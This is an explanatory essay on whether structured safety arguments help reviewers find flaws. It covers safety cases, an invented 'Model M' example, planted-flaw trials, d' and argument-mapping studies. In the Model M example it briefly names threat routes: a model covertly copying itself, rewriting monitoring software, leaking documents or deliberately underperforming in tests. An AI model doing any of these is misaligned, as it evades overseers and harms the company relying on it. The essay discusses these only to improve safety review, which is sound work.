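# Do structured safety arguments help reviewers find flaws in claims about AI risk?

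## What is a structured safety argument, and who has to review one?

A structured safety argument is an argument that a system is safe enough, written so that a reader can see each claim, inference and piece of evidence separately. The best-known kind is the safety case, which engineers in Britain's hazardous industries have written for decades and AI developers have begun to write about their models. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a rigorous body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument always concerns a stated use, because a machine that is safe for trained operators may be dangerous for others to use. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments with the same structure about other properties, such as security.

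The people who write a structured safety argument usually want to operate the system. Someone else has to decide whether to believe them, and it is an open question how much the structure helps that reviewer find mistakes.

### From Windscale to AI models

The method grew out of three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. These disasters led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. The practice has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence.

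Structured safety arguments replaced, or at least supplemented, a simpler approach in which investigators studied accidents, regulators wrote rules to prevent them from happening again, and companies showed that they had followed the rules. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that rules drawn from past accidents do little to anticipate new kinds of failure. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe. This approach has worked very well for aircraft that resemble earlier ones. The historical record is less useful for a new kind of system, so a company needs to explain why its evidence is enough.

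AI developers are in that position with nearly every model, because a new model has no accident record and its abilities may differ a good deal from those of the model before it. Some developers' safety policies therefore call for a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before a model with dangerous abilities goes into use. Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is, usually in prose divided into claims and seldom with a diagram. The developer may conclude that the risk is low but not low enough to ignore.

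A bad safety case can cause harm. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official report found that the aircraft's safety case, which was meant to expose flaws, was "riddled with errors". In a passage that Hawkins quotes, Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention.

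### The parts of an argument

Rushby divides an assurance case into a claim, which states the property the author wants to establish; evidence about the system's design, construction and testing; and an argument connecting the two. The argument consists of small steps, each supporting one claim with evidence, lower-level claims, or both. Further steps support the lower-level claims in the same way, until the lowest steps use only evidence.

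The inference is the reason for thinking that a step's evidence supports its claim. In safety work it is nearly always inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely without proving it. Context specifies what the words of a claim refer to, such as which version of a product or which conditions of use. An assumption is something the step needs to be true but does not establish. In Rushby's example, engineers show that an aircraft part is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. The conclusion that the part is safe follows only if there is no other mode.

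Two notations for drawing safety arguments are widely used. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, links goals (its term for claims) to the strategies that support them, and links both to context and evidence, with a different shape for each. Hawkins illustrates it with an insulin pump. The top goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and three context boxes beside it specify the pump and define "adequately safe" and routine use. The strategy below is to address each credible hazard in turn, which leads to separate goals for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

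The British consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that links each claim to the argument and evidence that support it. Rushby finds that CAE and GSN diagrams look similar, apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, and differ more in emphasis. CAE calls for a fuller justification of each step, so the text attached to one step can run long, while the layout of a GSN diagram is meant to convey the overall direction of the argument.

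Researchers disagree about how far anyone can check such an argument by its form. Hawkins builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s broke arguments into data, a claim, a warrant that connects them, backing for the warrant, a qualifier (such as "probably") and rebuttals (circumstances in which the claim would not hold). Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. In ordinary logic, someone who knows that A implies B, and knows A, can conclude B without knowing what A and B stand for. Toulmin's scheme doesn't separate reasoning from subject matter in this way. Rushby wants to keep as much of that separation as possible, but accepts that most steps in a safety case are inductive and that experts have no agreed way to assess inductive arguments. A reviewer who understands the notation perfectly but knows little about the system can therefore check only part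 of the argument.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new AI system, Model M. The company and the model are invented. Its safety team writes:

> Model M is safe to use inside the company because it cannot complete a week-long software project unaided. Staff will use M as a coding assistant with command-line and web access. M could do serious harm by setting up a hidden copy of itself on our servers, or by rewriting our monitoring software so that it no longer reports what M does. Either would take a skilled engineer at least a week. We gave M ten projects of that length in a plain chat window and it finished none of them. We also asked the 13 engineers who know M best whether it could finish such a project alone, and 7 said no.

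Here is the same argument as an indented tree:

- **Claim 1:** Model M is safe to use inside the company.
  - *Context:* staff use M with a command line and access to the web.
  - *Inference:* serious harm would take a week-long project, and M cannot complete one.
  - **Claim 2:** Serious harm would take a week-long project.
    - *Inference:* each route to harm takes at least a week.
    - **Claim 2a:** Setting up a hidden copy would take at least a week.
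    - **Claim 2b:** Rewriting the monitoring software would take at least a week.
  - **Claim 3:** M cannot complete a week-long software project unaided.
    - *Inference:* a model that fails such projects, and that most engineers think unable to do them, is unable to do them.
    - *Assumption:* the test projects were no harder than the work that serious harm would require.
    - **Evidence A:** M finished none of ten projects. *Context:* plain chat window, no tools.
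    - **Evidence B:** 7 of 13 engineers said that M could not do it.

(Claims 2a and 2b have no evidence under them yet. GSN has a symbol for this, which marks a goal as undeveloped.)

At least four things are wrong with the argument. The first is a mismatch of scope, meaning that the evidence is about a different system from the one in the claim. M could only write text in the chat window where it was tested, but in the planned use it will run programs and look things up. A model with tools can often complete tasks that it fails without them.

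The survey figure is also wrong. Somebody entered one engineer's "yes" as a "no", so only 6 of the 13 actually said "no", and the majority thinks that M *could* do the project. This is false evidence, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

The inference from ten failures to "cannot" is also weak. A model that succeeds at one such project in four would still fail ten independent projects in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). That calculation assumes the testers saw M at its best, but a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance by the model would produce the same ten failures.

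The last flaw is that the argument leaves out a route to harm that does not need a week-long project. M has access to the web and to the company's files, so it could send confidential documents to an outsider in a minute or two.

### Which of these could a diagram show?

The tree seems most likely to help reviewers find the mismatch of scope. In the paragraph, the two facts are three sentences apart, and neither sentence looks odd alone. The tree labels both as context, so a reviewer comparing the context lines will see "command line" and then "no tools". But the author must have written both lines, and the reviewer must compare them. Rushby complains that the exact meaning of GSN's context boxes is unsettled and that no software tool checks one against another.

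A diagram shows the reviewer where to look for the weak inference. The tree states that inference in a line under Claim 3, and it looks rather bold once it is in words. A bare arrow from evidence to claim would have shown much less, so CAE's requirement for a written justification may matter more here than the choice of shapes. But to recognize that the step is weak, and not just that it exists, the reviewer needs to know something about how models behave in tests.

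A reviewer can't spot false evidence by reading the argument, because the line "7 of 13" looks the same whether the count is right or wrong. To find an error, the reviewer has to get the survey forms and count them. A diagram can at most show which figures the conclusion depends on, and so which forms to ask for.

Nothing in a diagram points to an omission unless the format requires the author to state that the list is complete. The tree could have included the assumption "there is no other route to serious harm" under Claim 2, much like Rushby's assumption about aircraft modes, and a sceptical reader would have started thinking of other routes at once. CAE's guidance does list such conditions for each standard way of dividing a claim. But the problem easily returns. The insulin pump's strategy covers the hazards in the company's hazard log, so any hazard that nobody logged will also be missing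 from the diagram, which will still look complete.

All of this is inferred from how the notations are designed. Real reviewers may skip the context lines or find the missing route in the paragraph without help.

Such a reviewer is looking for what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an argument may fail. The concept is closest to Toulmin's earlier idea of a rebuttal. "M had no tools in the test" is a defeater for Claim 3, but it need not refute the claim. The company could repeat the ten projects with tools, and if M failed again, the argument would be stronger than before the challenge.

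On most accounts, the obstacle to finding defeaters is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. It most obviously affects the author, who wants to use Model M and stops looking after thinking of two slow routes to harm, but reviewers are susceptible too. Rushby sees two separate difficulties in evaluating an assurance case. One is deciding how much a known doubt about one part should count against the whole. The other is that the people making that judgment are fallible, mainly because of confirmation bias.

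### Who does the reviewing

Until recently, outside review of AI developers' safety claims was mostly arranged privately. That is changing in the United States, at least in companies' stated commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments dated 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that they had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced deadlines also include no rule about the form in which a company must present its reasoning.

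Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but is right that these definitions are missing. Desai's warning about narrow scopes applies directly to Model M. If an assessor agrees to a scope that leaves out a major risk, customers may take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

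In Britain, the complaint is that no such duty exists. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the third of which is a lack of independent verification of safety claims. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

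Many people may soon review safety arguments for a living without an accepted method for doing it. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and one of the auditors interviewed there, thinks an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people, and an audit team needs expertise to match each role on the development team. If Chiodo is right, a better layout will do little for a reviewer who cannot question the engineers behind the survey. It could still help a reviewer who has that access decide which engineers to question, and about what.

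A structured format can help an argument's author, its readers or its reviewers, and people who recommend structured arguments do not always say which they have in mind. It can help the author reason. The Model M tree contains an assumption about the difficulty of the test projects that the paragraph leaves out, and an author who had to write it down might have gone back and checked it. A format can also help readers understand and remember the argument. Hawkins gives this kind of reason for keeping arguments about the hazards themselves apart from arguments about, say, staff competence, because mixing them produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose track of the main argument. Finally, a format can help reviewers who did not write the argument detect what is wrong with it. It can provide one of these benefits without the others. A reader could answer every question about what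 the Model M tree claims, and which evidence supports which claim, and still not notice that the tested model had no tools.

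## How would one measure whether a format helps reviewers find flaws?

The direct way to measure this is a planted-flaw trial. An experimenter takes a safety argument that experts have already checked, adds errors to it, and writes one version in prose and another in the structured format. The experimenter randomly assigns each reviewer one version, then counts how many planted flaws the reviewer reports and how many sound steps the reviewer reports as flawed.

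If a team of reviewers finds twelve flaws in a structured argument, the review may have been worth doing, but the count doesn't show that the format helped. The same team might have found twelve in a prose version, or fifteen. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, or how many of the twelve were really flaws. People who volunteer to try a new format may also read more carefully than usual. Giving the same team the prose first and the diagram afterwards doesn't help much, because people usually notice more on a second reading, whatever the layout.

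### Making the comparison fair

Random assignment accounts for differences between the reviewers, but the two documents can also differ in content. The Model M tree, for instance, contained an assumption that the paragraph left out. If reviewers did better with the tree, the extra sentence might be the reason. An experimenter who wants to test the layout should therefore give both groups the same content. Testing the whole method, including what it prompts authors to write down, is also reasonable, but the result won't separate help for the author from help for the reviewer.

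Both versions should also argue for the same conclusion, because the conclusion can affect how many errors reviewers find. Leopold and colleagues sent more than 200 journal reviewers an invented clinical trial in one of two versions, which reported either a positive result or no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, each version had the same methods section and five planted errors, yet reviewers rated the methods higher in the positive version. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

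It is better to let reviewers comment freely and have markers match the comments to a list of steps drawn up beforehand. Asking reviewers to judge every step in a numbered list would be simpler, but it would give the prose group a structured list, which is what the trial is supposed to test. The markers shouldn't know which version a reviewer read, so someone has to reword comments that reveal it, such as "the box at the bottom left". Experts also need to check the supposedly sound steps. Otherwise, if a reviewer spots a real flaw that nobody planted, the markers will count it as a false alarm.

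### Hits, false alarms and d'

A reviewer who objects to every step in an argument will find all the flaws, but the objections won't show which steps are flawed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, accounts for this by using both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the reviewer wrongly reports as flawed.

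Signal detection theory assumes that each step arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed steps arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some sound steps look worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer reports a step when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both hits (flawed steps reported) and false alarms (sound steps reported). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the only way to get both more hits and fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap. A higher hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that reviewers have become better at seeing flaws, because they may only have become more willing to report steps.

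The usual measure of how well someone separates the two kinds of step is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed steps from sound ones. A reviewer with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d' of about 2.

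Suppose that the prose group in a trial finds 60 per cent of the flaws and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound steps, while the diagram group finds 75 per cent of the flaws and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the sound steps.

- Prose: d' = 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.10
- Diagram: d' = 0.674 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.93

The diagram group finds more flaws but is worse at telling flawed steps from sound ones. In an argument with 8 flaws and 40 sound steps, a typical diagram reviewer would find about one more flaw than a prose reviewer but would also wrongly object to eight more sound steps. If the prose group had objected as readily as the diagram group, with false alarms on 40 per cent of the sound steps, its d' of 1.10 implies that it would have found 80 per cent of the flaws.

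A regulator might still prefer the diagram group's results, since missing a flaw in a safety argument can be far worse than having to answer a mistaken objection. But the regulator could instead tell reviewers of prose to be more suspicious, which takes less work than redrawing the argument as a diagram.

The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of step, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test this, so it is worth also asking reviewers how confident they are in each objection, since graded answers do allow a test. If a reviewer finds none or all of the flaws, z is infinite, and experimenters have to pool reviewers or adjust the extreme scores.

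Misinformation researchers have disagreed about whether training improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed experiments on games meant to help people spot fake news. It concluded that the games made players more inclined to call any news false, without making them better at telling true from false. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation did improve people's ability to tell the two apart. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls the newer result a direct rebuttal of the earlier one, which covered just eight studies. The larger analysis probably deserves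 more weight, but neither team could have addressed the question without data on how people judged true stories.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues counted both hits and false alarms for a structured peer-review tool in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019). They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After online training, each used the tool to check one real manuscript, item by item, for missing information and for a switched primary outcome, meaning that the main result in the paper was not the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared these answers with the journals' own reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts, and took the judgment of experienced systematic reviewers as correct. The d' values below are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates in this study.

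| Problem | Reviewers | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Junior, with tool | 86% | 39% | 1.36 |
| Incomplete reporting | Journals' own | 20% | 23% | −0.10 |
| Switched outcome | Junior, with tool | 61% | 23% | 1.02 |
| Switched outcome | Journals' own | 11% | 2% | 0.83 |

For incomplete reporting, the junior researchers raised more false alarms but were also much better at telling good reporting from bad. The journals' reviewers objected to complete reporting about as often as to incomplete reporting. For switched outcomes, the junior researchers' hit rate was more than five times as high but d' was hardly different, so most of that gain could come from a greater readiness to object. The comparison was not randomized, though. The junior researchers had one narrow job, while the journals' reviewers had a whole paper to assess and may have noticed gaps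 they didn't mention.

### How much do experts find without help?

Scientific peer review provides the most useful baseline, because journal editors have been planting errors in papers to test reviewers since the 1990s. Peer reviewers, like safety reviewers, read a written argument by people who want it accepted.

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes two early studies that planted errors in papers and sent them to reviewers. Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In one error, the invented researchers flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment. The 203 reviewers who replied missed 68 per cent of the major errors and 75 per cent of the minor ones. Godlee and colleagues took a real paper that the *BMJ* had accepted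 and, with its authors' consent, added eight errors. The 221 reviewers who responded found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 of them, depending on the group. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found.

The *BMJ* later tested whether training would help. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned 609 reviewers to a day of face-to-face training, a self-teaching package or no training. The reviewers received three papers during the study, each with nine major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors on the three papers, or 29 to 33 per cent.

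Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, sent two to three months after the training, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten trials of reviewer training and found only one that measured error detection. Its figures (3.25 errors with training, 2.7 without) match the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they are not independent confirmation.

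The trained *BMJ* reviewers also recommended rejecting the second paper more often. The rejection rates were 92 per cent in the self-taught group, 84 per cent in the workshop group and 76 per cent in the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for papers this bad, but the experimenters didn't count false alarms or give any reviewer a clean paper, so we can't tell whether training made reviewers more perceptive or only harsher.

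Reviewers may notice more errors than these hit rates suggest because, as Boudreau points out, such studies count only the errors that reviewers report. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers in the migraine study recommended acceptance, so most reached the right verdict without mentioning most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because the *BMJ* reviewers who didn't reject the papers had less reason to stop and found fewer errors. Fewer than 40 per cent of these reviewers mentioned biased randomization, the error that reviewers caught most often.

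A full list of flaws matters more for a safety argument than for a journal paper, because if a reviewer reports only one flaw, the company can fix it and resubmit the argument with the others still in it. A trial of formats should therefore ask reviewers to list every flaw they see, and should record their overall verdict separately.

More recent planted-error studies have tested AI reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them between March and June 2026. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. *BMJ* reviewers found a much smaller share, but in different papers with different errors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments and the one that caught 30 made 125, so part of the gap may reflect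 how readily each system comments. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found about 71 per cent of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81 per cent in machine-learning papers. Anyone running a format trial now has to decide whether the human reviewers may use such tools, since a diagram is less valuable if it mainly helps people find errors that software would have caught anyway.

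### How many reviewers would a trial need?

Suppose that reviewers of prose find 30 per cent of the flaws, as the *BMJ* reviewers did, and that a rise to 45 per cent would justify the trouble of a new format. By the usual standards, a trial should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The number of judgments needed in each group is then

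n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

where one judgment is one reviewer either reporting or missing one flaw. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

With eight flaws in the argument, 20 reviewers per group would supply 160 judgments, which would be enough if the judgments were independent. But a reviewer who catches one flaw is more likely to catch another, so eight judgments from one person provide less information than eight from different people. If the correlation between one reviewer's judgments is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many judgments, or 272 from 34 reviewers per group. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs 62 reviewers per group.

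The *BMJ* trial gives a rough idea of the real correlation. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally able and all errors equally easy to find, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The extra spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, which would raise the number of reviewers needed from 34 to 37.

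A trial of this size could still miss a change in false alarms. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, with 20 sound steps per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, would take about 43 reviewers per group. If everyone reads the same argument, adding reviewers won't show whether the result depends on those eight flaws. A good trial would use several arguments, but this would make it more expensive, especially as few people know enough about AI safety to review them.

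### What would such a trial miss?

Nobody knows in advance which flaws a real review should find, so experimenters plant some. Litvak warns that planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make, and that nobody knows how common each kind of real error is. The experimenter's choice of errors can therefore strongly affect the result. Planting mostly scope mismatches, like the missing tools in Model M's test, will probably make diagrams look good, while planting mostly false figures will make every format look useless. People with no stake in the format should choose the flaws, and the experimenter should report results separately for each kind. Using flaws found in past reviews would make the test more realistic but leave out any that those reviewers missed.

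Trials are also short. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* study spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers 109. A serious review of an AI developer's safety argument can take weeks. With that much time, reviewers of prose could draw their own diagram, and the advantage of receiving one might disappear. But more time could also increase the advantage, because reviewers need time to learn a notation and a diagram may be more useful for a very long report than for the few pages they can review in an afternoon. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

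Safety reviewers often work in teams. If three reviewers each found 30 per cent of the flaws independently, together they would find 66 per cent, but in practice they would tend to find the same obvious ones. A format could therefore help each reviewer find more flaws without helping the team, if a teammate would have caught those flaws anyway. The trial should also count the flaws that teams find.

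The biggest difference between planted-flaw studies and real reviews may be that real reviewers can ask questions. In the usual study, reviewers have only the document, so one who wants to see the survey forms can't ask for them. An experimenter could let reviewers send questions to someone who plays the author and answers from a prepared script. The experimenter could then measure whether the diagram group asked for the survey forms more often than the prose group.

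## Does mapping an argument help people see what is wrong with it?

An argument map is a box-and-arrow diagram of the reasons for and against a claim. Researchers have been testing argument maps for more than twenty years, though apparently never with planted flaws. Most of the experiments were on students who learned to draw maps themselves. A safety reviewer is more likely to receive a map that the developer drew, and there is much less evidence about people who are given someone else's map.

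### How to build a map

The mapper first finds the conclusion, which may be anywhere in the text, and puts it at the top, with the reasons for believing it underneath. A reason usually consists of several co-premises, claims that support the conclusion only together. "Socrates is human" doesn't show that Socrates is mortal unless all humans are mortal, so both claims belong to one reason and share one arrow. Twardy (2004), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that students' most common error was to draw co-premises as separate reasons. This makes an argument look stronger than it is, because if one of two separate reasons fails, the other should still support the conclusion.

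People often leave out obvious premises, such as that all humans are mortal. The mapper has to add these and mark them as additions. Twardy's students looked for them with two rules devised by Neil Thomason. The Rabbit Rule is "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits", which means that every important term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason. Under the Holding Hands rule, every important term in a premise must also appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. The mapper adds objections last, and these have their own co-premises and unstated premises.

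Here is a map of the opening sentence of the Model M argument, with one objection added:

- **Conclusion:** Model M is safe to use inside the company.
  - **Reason:**
    - M cannot complete a week-long software project unaided.
    - *Unstated:* a model that cannot complete such a project is safe to use inside the company.
  - **Objection:**
    - M could send confidential documents to an outsider in a minute or two.
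    - *Unstated:* a model that could do this is not safe to use inside the company.

The company's sentence doesn't state what makes a model safe, so the Rabbit Rule requires the first unstated premise, which looks much too strong once it is written down. The Holding Hands rule is useful lower in the argument, where the evidence is that M finished none of ten projects in a plain chat window. The phrase "plain chat window" doesn't appear in the claim that M cannot complete such a project, so the mapper has to add a premise that contains it, something like "a model that fails in a plain chat window would also fail with a command line and web access". Putting this premise in its own box makes the mismatch of scope explicit.

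### Why might a map expose a gap, and why might it not?

The usual argument for maps is that they reduce the load on memory. Someone reading prose may have to remember a claim for several pages before reaching its evidence. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, compare this to playing chess in one's head. They suspect that most readers simplify the argument as they read and then judge the simplified version, and that confirmation bias affects how they simplify it. A map keeps the structure in view, so readers can give more attention to judging each step.

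Drawing a map also forces people to make decisions that they can skip when reading. Twardy's students knew the Rabbit Rule by heart, but for the first half of the semester they usually left out the premise their argument most depended on, probably because they filled the gap in their heads without noticing. Twardy found such gaps "trivially easy to see" in someone else's map. That is encouraging for reviewers, who nearly always look at someone else's argument, but it is Twardy's impression from teaching rather than a measured result.

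On the other hand, a map contains only what the mapper put into it. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a teaching guide, points out that mapping software neither analyses a text nor checks whether an argument is valid. If Model M's safety team writes "M finished none of ten projects" in the box and leaves out the chat window, every term has a partner and the map no longer shows the mismatch. Thomason's rules also check words rather than truth, so the unstated premise about week-long projects satisfies both rules even though it is false.

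Redrawing information as a diagram doesn't always help, even with simple logic puzzles. In *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* (1993), people had to draw conclusions from statements such as "Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both". Diagrams that only restated the premises with icons made no difference. The experimenters then designed diagrams that showed the alternative possibilities more explicitly, and these helped. An argument map shows such alternatives only if somebody has already thought of them and added them as objections.

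### What do students gain from mapping courses?

The best-known courses began in the late 1990s at the University of Melbourne, where the philosopher Tim van Gelder had students spend a semester mapping arguments with software built for the task. The students took a multiple-choice test, usually the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, at the start and end of the semester. Researchers report the gain as an effect size, the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

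Twardy, who came from Monash University, was sceptical at first. Monash's philosophers had accepted a challenge to compare their students' gains with those of Melbourne's students, and the Monash students gained much less. Twardy then took over the lectures at Melbourne, partly to find out whether the gains depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm. By Twardy's own account, the first half of the course was poorly taught, but the students still made about 90 per cent of the usual gain.

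Monash later built its own mapping course, described in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009). After each step, students got automated feedback on whether they had labelled a claim correctly. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a Princeton seminar in which first-year students mapped passages from philosophy papers. The table gives the gains from these courses. The figures for van Gelder's courses and for the Monash comparison groups come from a review of earlier work in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011).

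| Course | Test | Mapping students' gain | Comparison students' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, reported in 2000 | Watson-Glaser | 0.41 (53 students) | 0.02 (32 students) |
| Melbourne, reported in 2004 | California | 0.80 (51 students) | no comparison group |
| Melbourne, new lecturer | California | 0.72 (class of about 135) | no comparison group |
| Monash, with automated feedback | California | 0.45 (43 students) | 0.19 (65 students) |
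| Monash, without automated feedback | California | 0.22 (41 students) | 0.19 (same 65 students) |
| Princeton | LSAT Logical Reasoning | 0.77 (105 students) | 0.11 (56 students) |

None of these courses assigned students to groups at random. In the Melbourne comparison reported in 2000, one set of students took the ordinary course in the first semester and another took the mapping course in the second, so the mapping students had spent an extra half-year at university. The Monash results support mapping the least. Students who did mapping exercises without automated feedback gained hardly more than those in the ordinary critical-thinking course, while those who got the feedback gained about twice as much. This pattern suggests that the feedback mattered more than the diagrams, although Dwyer notes that the Monash team did not report whether the differences between groups were statistically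 significant.

The Princeton study is the most convincing of these. Most of Cullen and colleagues' comparison students had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place, and the test was more reliable, taken from the American law-school entrance exam. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, and comparison students about 0.5 more (d = 0.71 for the difference). Part of that gap arose because the seminar students started with lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still well beyond what chance would explain. A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also gave higher marks to 15 seminar essays than to 44 essays from a lecture course (d = 0.87). The gap was widest in how well students understood the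 arguments.

The law-school test is closer to a reviewer's job than most tests are, because in some questions candidates have to identify what is wrong with a short argument. But they choose the flaw from a list, which is easier than noticing it unprompted, and Cullen and colleagues report only total scores, not separate scores for these questions.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Abrami and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching found an average effect of 0.30 across 341 effects, according to TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*.

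Van Gelder's figure for mapping courses, 0.7, is more than twice Abrami and colleagues' 0.30, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.30 comes from studies that compared students who received the teaching with students who did not. The 0.7 is a raw gain, so it includes whatever the students would have learned anyway. Van Gelder estimates that at about 0.1 for a semester at university, which leaves about 0.6.

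The choice of test probably inflates the figure further. Cullen and colleagues note that the two versions of the California test share identical or barely altered questions. They also cite studies in which mapping students took both the California test and the harder law-school test, and gained only a third as much on the law-school test. At that ratio, a gain of 0.7 would be a little over 0.2 on the law-school test, although the Princeton students gained far more than that.

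Good teaching without maps may achieve much the same. In Abrami and colleagues' meta-analysis, courses that combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring had an average effect of 0.57. Hitchcock (2015) thinks this combination, taught within an ordinary subject, may be the most effective method of all, although he reports in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* that the largest improvements have come mainly from courses focused on computer-assisted mapping. The Princeton seminar also included plenty of discussion and coaching.

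### Is it the maps or the practice?

Cullen and colleagues designed their seminar so that students would practise analysing arguments for at least ten hours a week, and instructors wrote comments on each student's work. The comparison students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues accept that their study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the maps. Most of this research has the same confound. For example, *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) compared an eight-week online mapping course with no instruction.

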